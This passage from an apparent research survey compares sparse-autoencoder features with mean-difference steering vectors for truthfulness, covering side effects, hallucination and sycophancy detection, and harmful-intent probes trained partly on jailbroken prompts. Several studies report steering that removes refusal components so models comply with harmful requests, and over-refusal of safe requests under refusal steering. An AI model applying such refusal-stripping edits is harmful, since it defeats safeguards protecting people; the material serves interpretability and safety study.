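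Researchers compared two interventions, one using feature levels from the SAE's own encoder and the other using levels from a separate calculation that fits the same activation. They rescaled the second intervention to match the first, either in total norm or in KL divergence. On 304 new inputs for Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder's version switched the model's preference on 175. Under norm matching, the second version failed to switch 11 of those 175 and switched one input that the encoder's version had not. Under KL matching, the two versions agreed on every input. Whether the interventions appeared to differ therefore depended on how their strengths were matched.

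Matching the norm separately at each token can work better than KL matching. On 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself", the average gap between the two versions, measured in logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities), was 0.012 under per-token norm matching, 0.047 under KL matching and 0.085 under total-norm matching.

Both versions used the same dictionary, so the study doesn't show whether SAE or dense steering does less damage. Zhang and colleagues also matched KL divergence on the test inputs, and that divergence depends partly on the probabilities of the two answers. In a truthfulness test, this matching would partly equalise the effect researchers want to compare. It would be better to set the strength on separate text and report the results under both kinds of matching.

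### The side-effect ratio

Cho and colleagues measure side effects by counting the answers that steering changes:

$$\text{side-effect ratio}=\frac{\text{right answers lost}}{\text{right answers lost}+\text{wrong answers corrected}}$$

If steering changes $N$ answers in this sense and the ratio is $s$, the net gain is $N(1-2s)$, so a ratio of 0.5 means no net gain, however many answers changed. The table gives the counts for Gemma 2 2B on MMLU, with the net gain added. SPARE is another way of choosing SAE features.

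| Method | Lost | Corrected | Ratio | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrSteer-A | 182 | 697 | 0.21 | 515 |
| CorrSteer-P | 131 | 570 | 0.19 | 439 |
| SPARE | 138 | 542 | 0.20 | 404 |
| CAA | 186 | 515 | 0.27 | 329 |
| Fine-tuning | 1,108 | 1,616 | 0.41 | 508 |

CorrSteer-A and fine-tuning had almost the same net gain, but fine-tuning turned six times as many right answers wrong. CorrSteer-P and CAA each changed 701 answers, so they were equally strong by one reasonable measure. CorrSteer-P corrected 55 more answers than CAA and turned 55 fewer right answers wrong.

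As explained earlier, Cho and colleagues' CAA row probably doesn't represent dense steering with an ordinary mean difference. If it doesn't, this result isn't good evidence for dictionary features, and it doesn't support their claim that CAA's side effects come from its use of dense activations.

On SimpleQA, the two methods steered at very different strengths. CAA made 77 correct answers wrong and corrected 43 wrong ones, so the share of changed answers that became wrong was 0.64. CorrSteer-A made about 4 answers wrong and corrected about 6. CAA changed about twelve times as many answers, so its higher share may reflect stronger steering. CAA's counts are also inconsistent with its reported accuracy. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, so a net loss of 34 answers should lower accuracy by at least 0.8 points, but the reported drop was 0.07 points.

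The ratio covers only the task the researchers are trying to improve. A truthfulness vector could have a good ratio and still make the model much worse at arithmetic.

### Damage to unrelated abilities

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) measured this wider damage in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They looked for features that were active while Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, and chose the one that most reliably increased refusals when amplified. The table gives the results in percent with that feature clamped at 10 and 12. GSM8K is a set of math word problems, and attention steering makes some attention heads focus on a safety instruction in the prompt.

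| Method | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| Safety instruction | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 83.5 |
| Attention steering | 91.6 | 56.4 | 56.3 | 63.8 | 69.1 |
| SAE feature at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| SAE feature at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |

Raising the steering strength from 10 to 12 increased refusals of unsafe requests by only 5 points but lowered the MMLU score by another 23 points. At least on MMLU, part of the problem was that the model chose option C far too often. Refusals can't explain the lost points, because O'Brien and colleagues found none in the benchmark answers. Missing reconstruction error can't explain them either, because the researchers added it back.

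Attention steering and the SAE feature at 10 both made the model refuse about 91% of unsafe requests, so their side effects can be compared at nearly equal gain. The SAE feature caused fewer refusals of safe requests but a larger loss on TruthfulQA, and the losses on the other two benchmarks were similar. Intervening on a single feature therefore wasn't clearly more precise at this strength. The experiment didn't include a mean-difference direction.

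The researchers then amplified a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection to refusal. This could lower the benchmark scores even more, and in one answer the model said that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In Llama 3.1 8B, amplifying a refusal feature lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 59.1% and TruthfulQA accuracy from 68.7% to 64.6%. Forcing a feature with a narrow meaning to a high level on every token can evidently have broad effects.

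Mean-difference steering has similar side effects. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested seven behaviours in four models. For each, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect that kept the estimated loss on MMLU and two other benchmarks within a preset limit. The estimate was the pessimistic end of a confidence interval, so a setting could fail just because the test was too small to rule out a loss. Raj then tested each chosen setting, unchanged, on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 9 of 24 settings kept their effect and stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 did.

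Even the settings chosen under the 3-point budget lowered accuracy by an average of 10.2 points on GSM8K, which the budget didn't cover. The test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6%. The SAE feature in Phi-3 Mini would have exceeded even Raj's loosest budget, 5 points, but it had a different target and no such limit, so the comparison doesn't show that mean-difference directions are safer.

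Some evidence suggests that sparsity itself helps. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) compares two autoencoders that differ only in whether the training penalty favours sparse features. Steering with the sparse one moved activations toward the target about as well as steering with the other, and shifted them less relative to other classes. But this test measured distances between activations, not the quality of the answers, and it did not compare the sparse autoencoder with a mean-difference direction. The Whisper experiments are still the best evidence of less damage at a similar gain, although the advantage depended on the language of the recording.

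### Forecasting side effects

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* tests whether a feature's side effects can be predicted before steering with it, using 300 features in each of four models. The predictions use properties that can be measured without steering, such as how closely a feature's decoder direction resembles those of other features and how strongly it affects the output scores. The paper measures side effects by dividing the number of features that change noticeably in a later layer by the size of the change in the output.

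In Llama-3.1-8B, the features with the best predictions scored 0.209 on fresh texts and those with the worst scored 0.281, so the better group changed other features about a quarter less. The average sizes of their effects on the output were almost identical (12.82 and 12.85), so the difference isn't due to weaker steering. In Gemma-2-2B, the scores were much closer, at 0.433 and 0.450. The most useful predictor also varied between models, so someone with a new dictionary would first have to steer with a sample of its features to find out which predictor to use. A change in other features isn't necessarily harmful, and a low score doesn't mean that the model's answers stay correct.

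Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured the side effects of mean-difference directions. They steered three models toward about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and rated the output on 67 behaviours. Each direction changed 22 to 33 other behaviours on average. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while random directions changed the ratings by about 0.007 points.

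The effects weren't always mutual. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two directions can't predict this, since it's the same in both orders. Ong and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of a direction $v$ on behaviour $j$ as

$$r_j\cdot(Wv)$$

where the matrix $W$ approximates how a change at the steered layer carries over to a later one, and $r_j$ is a probe for the behaviour at that later layer. Both come from ordinary text without steering. Among the largest predicted side effects, the formula correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

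The formula does not depend on how $v$ was obtained. Researchers could use it to predict whether an SAE feature or a mean difference for the same target would affect fewer other behaviours, but neither forecasting study compares the two.

Another way to reduce side effects is to train a better SAE. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) train an SAE on activations from whichever layer matters most for predicting each token. They steered Llama-3.2-1B with features linked to helpful or harmful answers and had GPT-4o compare the steered answers with the originals. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-4o preferred the steered answer. TopK, in the table, is a standard kind of SAE.

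| Change to the features | ScopeSAE | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ones raised | 62.5 | 26.0 |
| Helpful ones lowered | 35.0 | 34.0 |
| Harmful ones raised | 35.7 | 50.0 |
| Harmful ones lowered | 62.9 | 40.0 |

Steering the same feature in opposite directions can separate the intended effect from general damage. If steering only made answers more or less helpful, the two win rates should be on opposite sides of 50% and average about 50%. For the helpful features, ScopeSAE's win rates average 48.8%, while TopK's average 30% because both raising and lowering the features made answers worse. Zeng and colleagues also report that ScopeSAE's side effects grew least as they increased the steering strength. They compared ScopeSAE only with other dictionaries, so their results don't show how it would compare with a mean-difference direction.

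### More truthful, less likely to refuse

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025), Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues found that making a model more truthful can have the side effect of making it more willing to answer harmful requests. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, with an update so restricted that it amounts to one direction. They used this as a hallucination direction and steered the model the opposite way. The table shows, in percent, TruthfulQA accuracy and the share of harmful requests from two test sets that got an unsafe answer.

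| Coefficient | TruthfulQA | Unsafe answers, AdvBench | Unsafe answers, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| −1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| −2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| −3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| −4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| −5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

No setting both raised accuracy by a large amount and left refusals intact. Settings down to −2 raised accuracy by only about one point. At −3, accuracy was almost 6 points above the starting level, but the model gave unsafe answers to more than a quarter of the AdvBench requests. ITI, which steers with mean differences, also increased unsafe answers, so the problem isn't limited to this way of finding a direction.

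To look for a cause, Mahmoud and colleagues switched off attention heads one at a time. They scored each head by how much more switching it off lowered the log-probability of a wrong answer than that of the right one, so a high score means the head supports the wrong answer. They scored heads in a similar way for refusals and found that many heads were important for both wrong answers and refusals. Disabling 20 of these heads made the model much more likely to answer harmful requests.

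The overlap suggests that hallucination and refusal share a mechanism, but doesn't prove this. Disabling heads that support refusal should weaken refusal, whatever else those heads do. The steering table also has no row for random directions, so part of the effect could come from strong steering in any direction.

The researchers then used an SAE to separate the two signals during fine-tuning. They trained it on the outputs of the shared heads, discarded the features associated with hallucination, and kept a set specific to refusal. At each training step, they removed the part of the weight update that lay in the space $S$ spanned by those refusal features:

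$$g^{\perp}=g-\Pi_S(g)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient that would normally determine the update, and $\Pi_S(g)$ is its projection onto $S$. After fine-tuning on common-sense questions with this method, the model gave unsafe answers to 0.58% of AdvBench requests, compared with 2.88% after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. Its single-answer score on TruthfulQA was 36.5% with the method, 33.2% with LoRA and 34.8% before fine-tuning.

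This method changes the model's weights and adds nothing to the activations when the model runs, so it isn't steering. It also used 200 harmful prompts during training, which may explain part of its advantage over ordinary LoRA. Running the same procedure with a dense refusal direction in place of the SAE features would show whether the dictionary was necessary. It is still unknown whether steering with a truth-related SAE feature would preserve refusals better than steering with a mean difference.

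### One direction with several effects

All of these comparisons assume that a stronger push along a direction gives more of the same effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, shows that this assumption can fail. Hewitt trained a single vector $v$ that steers a model toward four different behaviours, including writing with negative sentiment, at four different strengths. Adding $\alpha_1v$ produces only the first behaviour, adding $\alpha_2v$ produces only the second, and so on.

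In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer a model toward a different task. Their sum steers it toward an unrelated third task. Adding directions therefore doesn't always combine their effects, even though a sum of dictionary features suggests that it should.

Hewitt's result refutes the claim that every direction, sparse or dense, has one fixed meaning, but it doesn't show how often ordinary steering vectors change their effect with strength. Hewitt optimised these vectors to have unusual effects, whereas mean differences and SAE features come from the model's natural activations. Hewitt answers this objection by arguing that averages in a space with thousands of axes are odd too, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than mean differences.

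Some results hint that they sometimes do. In the CorrSteer results above, refusals of harmful requests rose to 60% and then fell to 7.5% at double strength, though the model was breaking down at that point rather than switching to a new task. Raj found that mean-difference vectors for hallucination mostly worked as intended on two-option TruthfulQA questions, but not in free-form answers. The average hallucination rating for free-form answers was 1.86 out of 4 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so even steering away from hallucination made it slightly worse.

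Steering vectors may also lack the SAE feature for the concept they are meant to steer. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts into SAE features and found the intended concept's feature among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. This may be partly because steering vectors are hard to decompose with an SAE. Still, a feature's label describes the texts that naturally activate it, and steering often raises its activation far above natural levels, so neither the label nor a test at low strength guarantees its effect at high strength.

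### What a fair comparison would measure

To compare the two methods fairly on factuality, researchers would build both kinds of direction from the same labelled examples and apply them at the same layer and tokens. The SAE method should add the reconstruction error back after steering. Researchers would try a range of strengths for each method on separate questions, then compare the methods at strengths that produce the same gain in correct answers and at strengths that cause the same KL divergence. Steering with a random direction at each strength would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model at all.

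The results should give the numbers of correct, wrong and declined answers separately. Suppose one method gives 520 correct, 330 wrong and 150 declined answers out of 1,000, and another gives 450 correct, 250 wrong and 300 declined. The second makes 80 fewer errors but loses 70 correct answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a declined one 0, the second method is better only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.875 points. Readers couldn't weigh this trade-off from a single truth score. Counting how many answers moved from each category to each of the others would also help, because equal gains and losses cancel out in the totals.

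To measure how steering affects other abilities, *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommends small versions of popular benchmarks and perplexity on high-quality text. The benchmarks should include tests of mathematics, where Raj found losses that the protected benchmarks did not show, and of refusals of both harmful and safe requests. Fluency needs its own score because it can fall while the match with the target improves. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), which steers a model toward particular types of question, stronger steering kept improving that match but lowered the score for fluency and format.

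The test also needs enough questions to detect small differences. If two methods produce different outcomes on 100 of 1,000 questions, and one does better on 60 of those and the other on 40, they differ by 2 percentage points overall. A 60–40 split is only about two standard deviations from an even split, so a test with 50 or 200 questions would usually miss a difference of this size.

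## What readable features add to detection and auditing

Nobody can tell what a mean-difference direction represents by looking at its numbers. An SAE feature is easier to read because researchers can look up the texts that activate it and often a short label. Features don't reliably steer better than mean-difference directions, so the case for using them depends largely on whether their readability helps with other tasks, such as detecting false answers or finding out what a dense steering vector contains.

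### SAE probes on 113 datasets

A dense probe has thousands of weights and can fit accidental patterns in its training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful features has fewer ways to do this, which should help most when examples are scarce or unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes/no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page.

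For each SAE probe, they encoded the last token of every prompt, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those features alone. As baselines, they trained five kinds of classifier directly on Gemma-2-9B's activations. For each dataset, they used validation data to pick the best method, then measured its AUROC on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. Comparing the two results shows what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available when choosing a method without seeing the test results.

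With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers also cut the training set to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, but SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any setting. SAE probes had no advantage over logistic regression when the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels at random, and often did worse when test texts differed from training texts.

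One of those shifted tests asked whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A feature for living rooms scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. The feature's label was accurate for English, but the feature was narrower than its label suggests.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat the baseline on 8.7% of datasets when both methods used the whole prompt. The share was 2.2% when both used only the last token, and 19.6% when the SAE probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt but the baseline still used only the last token.

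The choice of layer may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the main tests at layer 20, where the baselines did best. If a model represents a concept with a few clear features at another layer, a sparse probe at layer 20 will miss them, while a dense probe can still combine many weak cues. A fairer test would select the layer separately for each method.

A single feature did have an advantage on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a feature that was active on ungrammatical text matched the corrected labels much more often than logistic regression did. The SAE wasn't trained on the labels, so it couldn't learn their errors. Across all sentences the two were about equally accurate, so the feature must have done worse where the labels were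 right. The advantage could still matter for truth, because a probe trained on annotators' labels may learn a misconception they share.

### Harmful intent in new kinds of prompt

Also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE probes could recognise prompts that ask for something harmful. They trained the probes on harmful requests from one dataset and ordinary instructions from another. They added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests, using text meant to get a model to comply. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and innocent tasks.

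A dense linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the kinds of prompt seen in training and 0.999 on new kinds. The best single feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features did fit it and also did well on new examples of the same kinds, but it was clearly worse on new kinds. The team had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful features would be less prone to accidental patterns.

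Part of the loss came from the SAE's reconstruction error. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations, its AUROC was about 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe's on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on new ones. The part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct therefore contained information that helped the probe generalise. Further SAE training on chat data reduced the gap on new prompts to 0.039.

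After these results, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues say the probing results alone wouldn't have justified this. They also cite AxBench, Kantamneni and colleagues' study, and a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They add that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour, which is closer to truthfulness than harmful intent is. They still consider SAEs useful for some purposes but think the field has invested too much in them.

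Readable features can help find mistakes in data. In an early version of the experiment, one feature separated harmful from harmless prompts very well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team fixed this before training the final probes, so the SAE contributed to the dense probe's near-perfect score.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written texts, where a punctuation feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 because the AI texts more often ended with a period. They could also find the flaw without an SAE, by running a dense probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and looking at where it scored highest. A dense probe combines everything into one score, so this method may reveal only the strongest pattern, whereas an SAE can show several patterns separately.

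### Known and unknown concepts

Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, disagreed with the DeepMind team about what the probing test shows. Marks argued that sparse probes might generalise no better than dense ones even if the dictionary described the model's activations perfectly. Whoever labels the data decides what counts as harmful intent, and the model may have no feature that matches their definition. A dense probe is trained to fit that definition, while an SAE learns its features without seeing it. A member of the team replied that SAEs should still be useful for tasks people care about, and that such a large gap between sparse and dense probes suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts.

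*Position* (2025) makes a related distinction between using known concepts and discovering unknown ones. The tasks where SAEs have done badly involve detecting or acting on a concept researchers already know. SAEs have done better at helping researchers discover concepts, such as an unsuspected bias in a model's output. Truth is mostly a known concept, because researchers can label true and false statements, but they still have to discover what else a truth direction has captured from those statements.

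Marks sees the most promise in cases where no available data can separate two explanations. Suppose that in every training example, the answer the model represents as true is also the one the human grader believes. A probe could then learn the model's representation or the grader's belief, and more examples of the same kind wouldn't show which. If the dictionary had a feature for each, a researcher could read the labels and discard the wrong one. Marks cites an experiment that removed gender from a classifier of biographies in this way, although deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Sycophancy raises the same problem, and readable features would be valuable if they solved it, because Ying and colleagues' general truth probes were close to chance on sycophantic lies.

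### Detecting hallucinated answers

Any SAE hallucination detector has to be compared with dense probes, which take little compute. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares linear probes with small neural networks in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and their AUROCs never differ by more than 0.01. Methods that sample several answers and compare them never exceed an AUROC of 0.55, and the best probe always scores at least 0.367 higher.

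Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, report better results with SAE features than with dense activations. They worked with Gemma-2-9B and first looked for layers where hallucinated answers move away from factual ones. For each layer, they measured the squared distance between an answer's feature activations and the average for factual answers. This distance grew much faster for hallucinated answers between layers 23 and 35. Within those layers, they scored each feature by how much it favours the wrong answer over the right one:

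$$C_f=z_f\,d_f\cdot(u_w-u_y)$$

Here $u_w$ and $u_y$ are again the directions that raise the scores of the wrong and right answers. Chen and colleagues kept the top 100 features and trained a logistic regression on them using HaluEval, so TriviaQA tests whether the detector generalises. The table compares its AUROC with those of SAPLMA and HaloScope, which use dense activations, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of sampled answers varies.

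| Detector | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | 0.929 | 0.804 |
| HaloScope | 0.844 | 0.789 |
| SAPLMA | 0.791 | 0.643 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.628 | 0.719 |

HalluSAE leads HaloScope by 0.085 on HaluEval but by only 0.015 on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA lead is smaller than the variation in the paper's own results, where apparently the same version of the method, with 420 features from all 42 layers, scores 0.91 on HaluEval in one ablation and 0.85 in another.

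The dense baselines may also be weak. HaloScope is designed to learn from unlabelled answers, while HalluSAE uses labels throughout. SAPLMA does use labels, but it scored 0.643 on TriviaQA, while 100 random SAE features from the same layers scored 0.68. The missing comparison is with an ordinary logistic regression on dense activations from layers 23 to 35, using the same labels.

HalluSAE gives more information about errors than a dense score can. One feature was most active on answers that wrongly gave the year 1993, and another on answers that confused famous people, such as Tolkien and Rowling. Someone checking answers could use these features to decide what to look up. But Chen and colleagues picked out four especially clear features from the top 50, and most of the features in HalluSAE's classifier later failed Nourbakhsh and colleagues' filter for format and topic.

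Other comparisons are closer. In AxBench, the mean difference detected concepts slightly better than SAE features chosen with labels. Vicentino found that a single feature separated known from unknown entities about as well as dense directions. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, SAE features preserved the signal in the raw activations and sometimes made it clearer.

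Xiong and colleagues found a hint that making features sparse discards some useful information. Their hallucination detector for retrieval-augmented generation worked better with feature values from before the SAE's activation function, which sets most values to zero, than with the final values. Each of the earlier values is a weighted sum of the activation's components plus a constant, like the output of a dense probe.

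### A sparse truth direction for sycophancy

Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, tried to detect answers in which a model agrees with the user against its own knowledge. They first asked the model neutrally whether true and false claims were correct, and trained a sparse logistic regression on its SAE features to tell the two apart. The weights give a truth direction in feature space. In a second prompt, the user confidently gives a wrong answer, and the model writes a short explanation and a verdict on whether the user is right. The gap is

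$$H=T-F$$

where $T$ is the truth score of the true claim in the neutral prompt and $F$ is the average truth score of the explanation, both standardised. A large gap should mean that the model recognises the truth but argues against it.

The table gives the AUROC of $H$ and two other scores for detecting sycophantic answers. The middle column uses only the explanation's score, with its sign reversed so that a low truth score predicts sycophancy. Shiromani and colleagues' baseline compares the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts before the model writes anything.

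| Model | Gap $H$ | Explanation alone, reversed | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.731 | 0.763 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.549 | 0.532 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.587 | 0.639 | 0.499 |

On Gemma and Llama, the explanation score alone detects sycophancy better than the gap does, so including what the model supposedly believes makes detection worse. The explanation score also has an unfair advantage, because the average in $F$ includes the tokens of the answer's last line, and an answer counts as sycophantic if that line says the user is correct. Anyone could classify these answers perfectly by reading that line. A more useful test would predict sycophancy before the line appears.

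The log-probability baseline is at or below chance, and Shiromani and colleagues don't compare their sparse direction with a dense probe trained on the same claims. They got much higher scores, 0.964 and 0.943, on two other models after fine-tuning the SAEs on sycophancy data. But they didn't try to keep the features readable during fine-tuning, and they describe the resulting SAEs as closer to specialised detectors than to ordinary dictionaries, so the higher scores aren't evidence that readable features improve detection.

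### Where a feature's label comes from

Language models write most feature labels, much as in Wang, Hu and colleagues' readability test. In the procedure that Smith and colleagues describe, the labelling model is given texts on which the feature is highly active, texts with lower activations, and random texts on which it is inactive. The label's score is the rank correlation between the model's predicted activations for new texts and the actual activations.

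Feature labels can be wrong. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A high average score for a dictionary can also be misleading. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE with a huge number of features that each respond to one pair of words, plus a few unreadable features that alone reconstruct the activations. Most features would have excellent labels, but someone reading them would learn almost nothing about the model. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

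Even a label with a perfect score describes only the texts that activate a feature, so a "deception" feature may be inactive when the model itself deceives someone. *The Secret Agenda* found this for most of the deception features it tested. The scoring procedure also never changes the feature's activation, so it can't show what steering with the feature does.

Researchers can instead label a direction by its effect on the model's answers. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) steer a model with each candidate direction on ten general instructions and have GPT-5.4 describe how the answers differ from the unsteered ones. They then steer on 128 new instructions, and a second model rates from 0 to 2 how well each answer fits the description. For truthfulness, this procedure would still need a fact-checker, because two directions might both make a model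 sound more careful while only one makes it more accurate.

### Splitting a steering vector into features

Feature labels can also help researchers audit a mean-difference vector. Such a vector is a weighted sum of decoder directions plus an error term, so researchers can read the labels of the features with the largest weights. They might find that a truth vector also includes features for formality or a preference for answer A.

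In 2024, Conmy and Nanda at Google DeepMind broke down two steering vectors for GPT-2 XL into features. The first vector was the difference between the activations for "Anger" and "Calm". The most active feature on "Anger" clearly represented anger and accounted for 16% of the total feature activation on the word's last token. Steering with this feature alone produced more angry words than steering with the full vector when both damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text equally. But the full vector came from a single pair of words, so it was noisier than a mean difference over hundreds of examples.

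The second vector was the difference between "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". It contained features for weddings, but also for the word "talk", plurals and the spaces used to pad the prompts to equal length. Removing two directions for spaces improved steering and stopped the model from writing double spaces. An audit should find this kind of confound. The correction left the rest of the vector intact, including the part that the SAE couldn't reconstruct.

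Steering got much worse when Conmy and Nanda built the vector only from hand-picked, readable features of the positive sentence. They had left out features active on the negative sentence, and subtracting the top three to five of these helped a great deal. They couldn't explain why, even though the first three appeared interpretable.

### Why the encoder misreads a difference

The simpler method of feeding the finished steering vector into the SAE's encoder fails. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* explains why, using a vector for corrigibility in Gemma 2 2B. The encoder adds a constant to each feature's value, and these constants outweigh the contribution of such a short vector. The researchers showed this by encoding a vector of zeros. Its most active feature, at 89.1, was also the most active for the corrigibility vector, at 95.0, and four of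 the top five features were the same.

Making the vector longer doesn't solve the problem, because the constants cancel components that all ordinary activations share, and a steering vector lacks those components whatever its length.

A second problem is that an SAE can't give a feature a negative weight. Of the features that were active on the examples, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones, so the steering vector should contain them with a minus sign, but the encoder sets them to zero. It can also activate the wrong feature in their place. One feature was strongly active on the negative examples, and its direction was nearly opposite to another feature's (cosine similarity −0.82). The steering vector pointed away from the first feature and therefore toward the second. The encoder then activated the second, although it was rarely active on any of the examples.

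A truth vector probably works partly by subtracting features typical of false statements. Encoding the vector directly would omit those features and might list unrelated ones. Encoding the individual examples first and then subtracting the averages avoids both problems, but each average then has its own reconstruction error.

### "Truthful" features in a sycophancy vector

Another approach, gradient pursuit, does without the encoder and searches for a few decoder directions whose weighted sum approximates the steering vector. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* describes its use on Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. For a refusal vector, two features related to refusal were enough to match or beat the original, and encoding harmful and harmless prompts separately gave the same two features.

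The sycophancy vector was harder to read. Its three-feature version had a weaker effect. Steered with it, the model said, "Yes, I agree that eating candy for every meal is not a good idea". One of the three features seemed to respond to repeated phrases, but it also tracked right answers. When the researchers gave the model an MMLU question with each possible answer letter in turn, the feature was most active on the right letter 56.1% of the time. The model itself answers 68.8% correctly, and guessing would give 25%. (The write-up also describes the 56.1% as accuracy on a yes/no version of the task, in which case it would be close to guessing.)

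These features were much worse at recognising correct answers on TruthfulQA. The feature may have responded to something about multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers had also built the sycophancy vector from multiple-choice answers, which could explain why the vector contained this feature. Depending on the test, someone could have labelled the feature "repetition", "sycophancy" or "truth".

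### A dictionary trained on differences

Hiramatsu and colleagues avoid part of the encoder problem by training an SAE on steering vectors instead of ordinary activations. They pair each activation from a positive text with the most similar one from a batch of negative texts, subtract, and train an SAE with 16 features on the differences. Because the SAE is trained on differences, its encoder can handle an ordinary mean difference. After rescaling the mean difference, they could reconstruct it with an average cosine similarity of 0.96.

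They used this to examine a vector meant to make models give unsafe answers, built from unsafe and safe responses. To their surprise or not, it hardly did so in most cases. The decomposition suggested why. Besides directions for hacking and explosives, the vector contained directions that made the model call a request illegal or withhold details. The researchers removed one of these rejection directions, $r$, from the vector:

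$$v'=v-(v\cdot r)\,r$$

Both vectors have length 1 here, and $v'$ is then rescaled to the original steering strength. The table shows how far the models complied with harmful requests on the StrongREJECT benchmark.

| Model and layer | Unsteered | Unsafe vector | Rejection removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 13 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 20 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
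| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

At Qwen's layer 13, removing one readable component made the vector about six times as effective. The other changes were small. A similar edit might strip a truth vector of a tendency to refuse or to write formally, but Hiramatsu and colleagues didn't test truthfulness.

The researchers tested how much the SAE contributed by replacing its 16 directions with 16 randomly chosen difference vectors and applying the same labelling and filtering. The filter keeps only directions that are relevant to the dataset, differ from one another and match their labels. Across eight combinations of dataset, model and layer, 36 SAE directions and 13 random ones passed. The researchers also measured consistency, meaning how similar a direction's effects were across instructions. In the seven combinations where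 any random directions passed, they were more consistent than the mean difference in five, so filtering alone explains part of the improvement. The SAE directions were more consistent than the random ones in six of the seven.

Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, was a stronger baseline. Its directions were more consistent than the SAE's in five of the eight combinations. However, removing its rejection direction raised Qwen's score at layer 13 only to 0.107, while removing the SAE's raised it to 0.352. With more directions, the SAE found finer distinctions, while singular value decomposition found few new ones.

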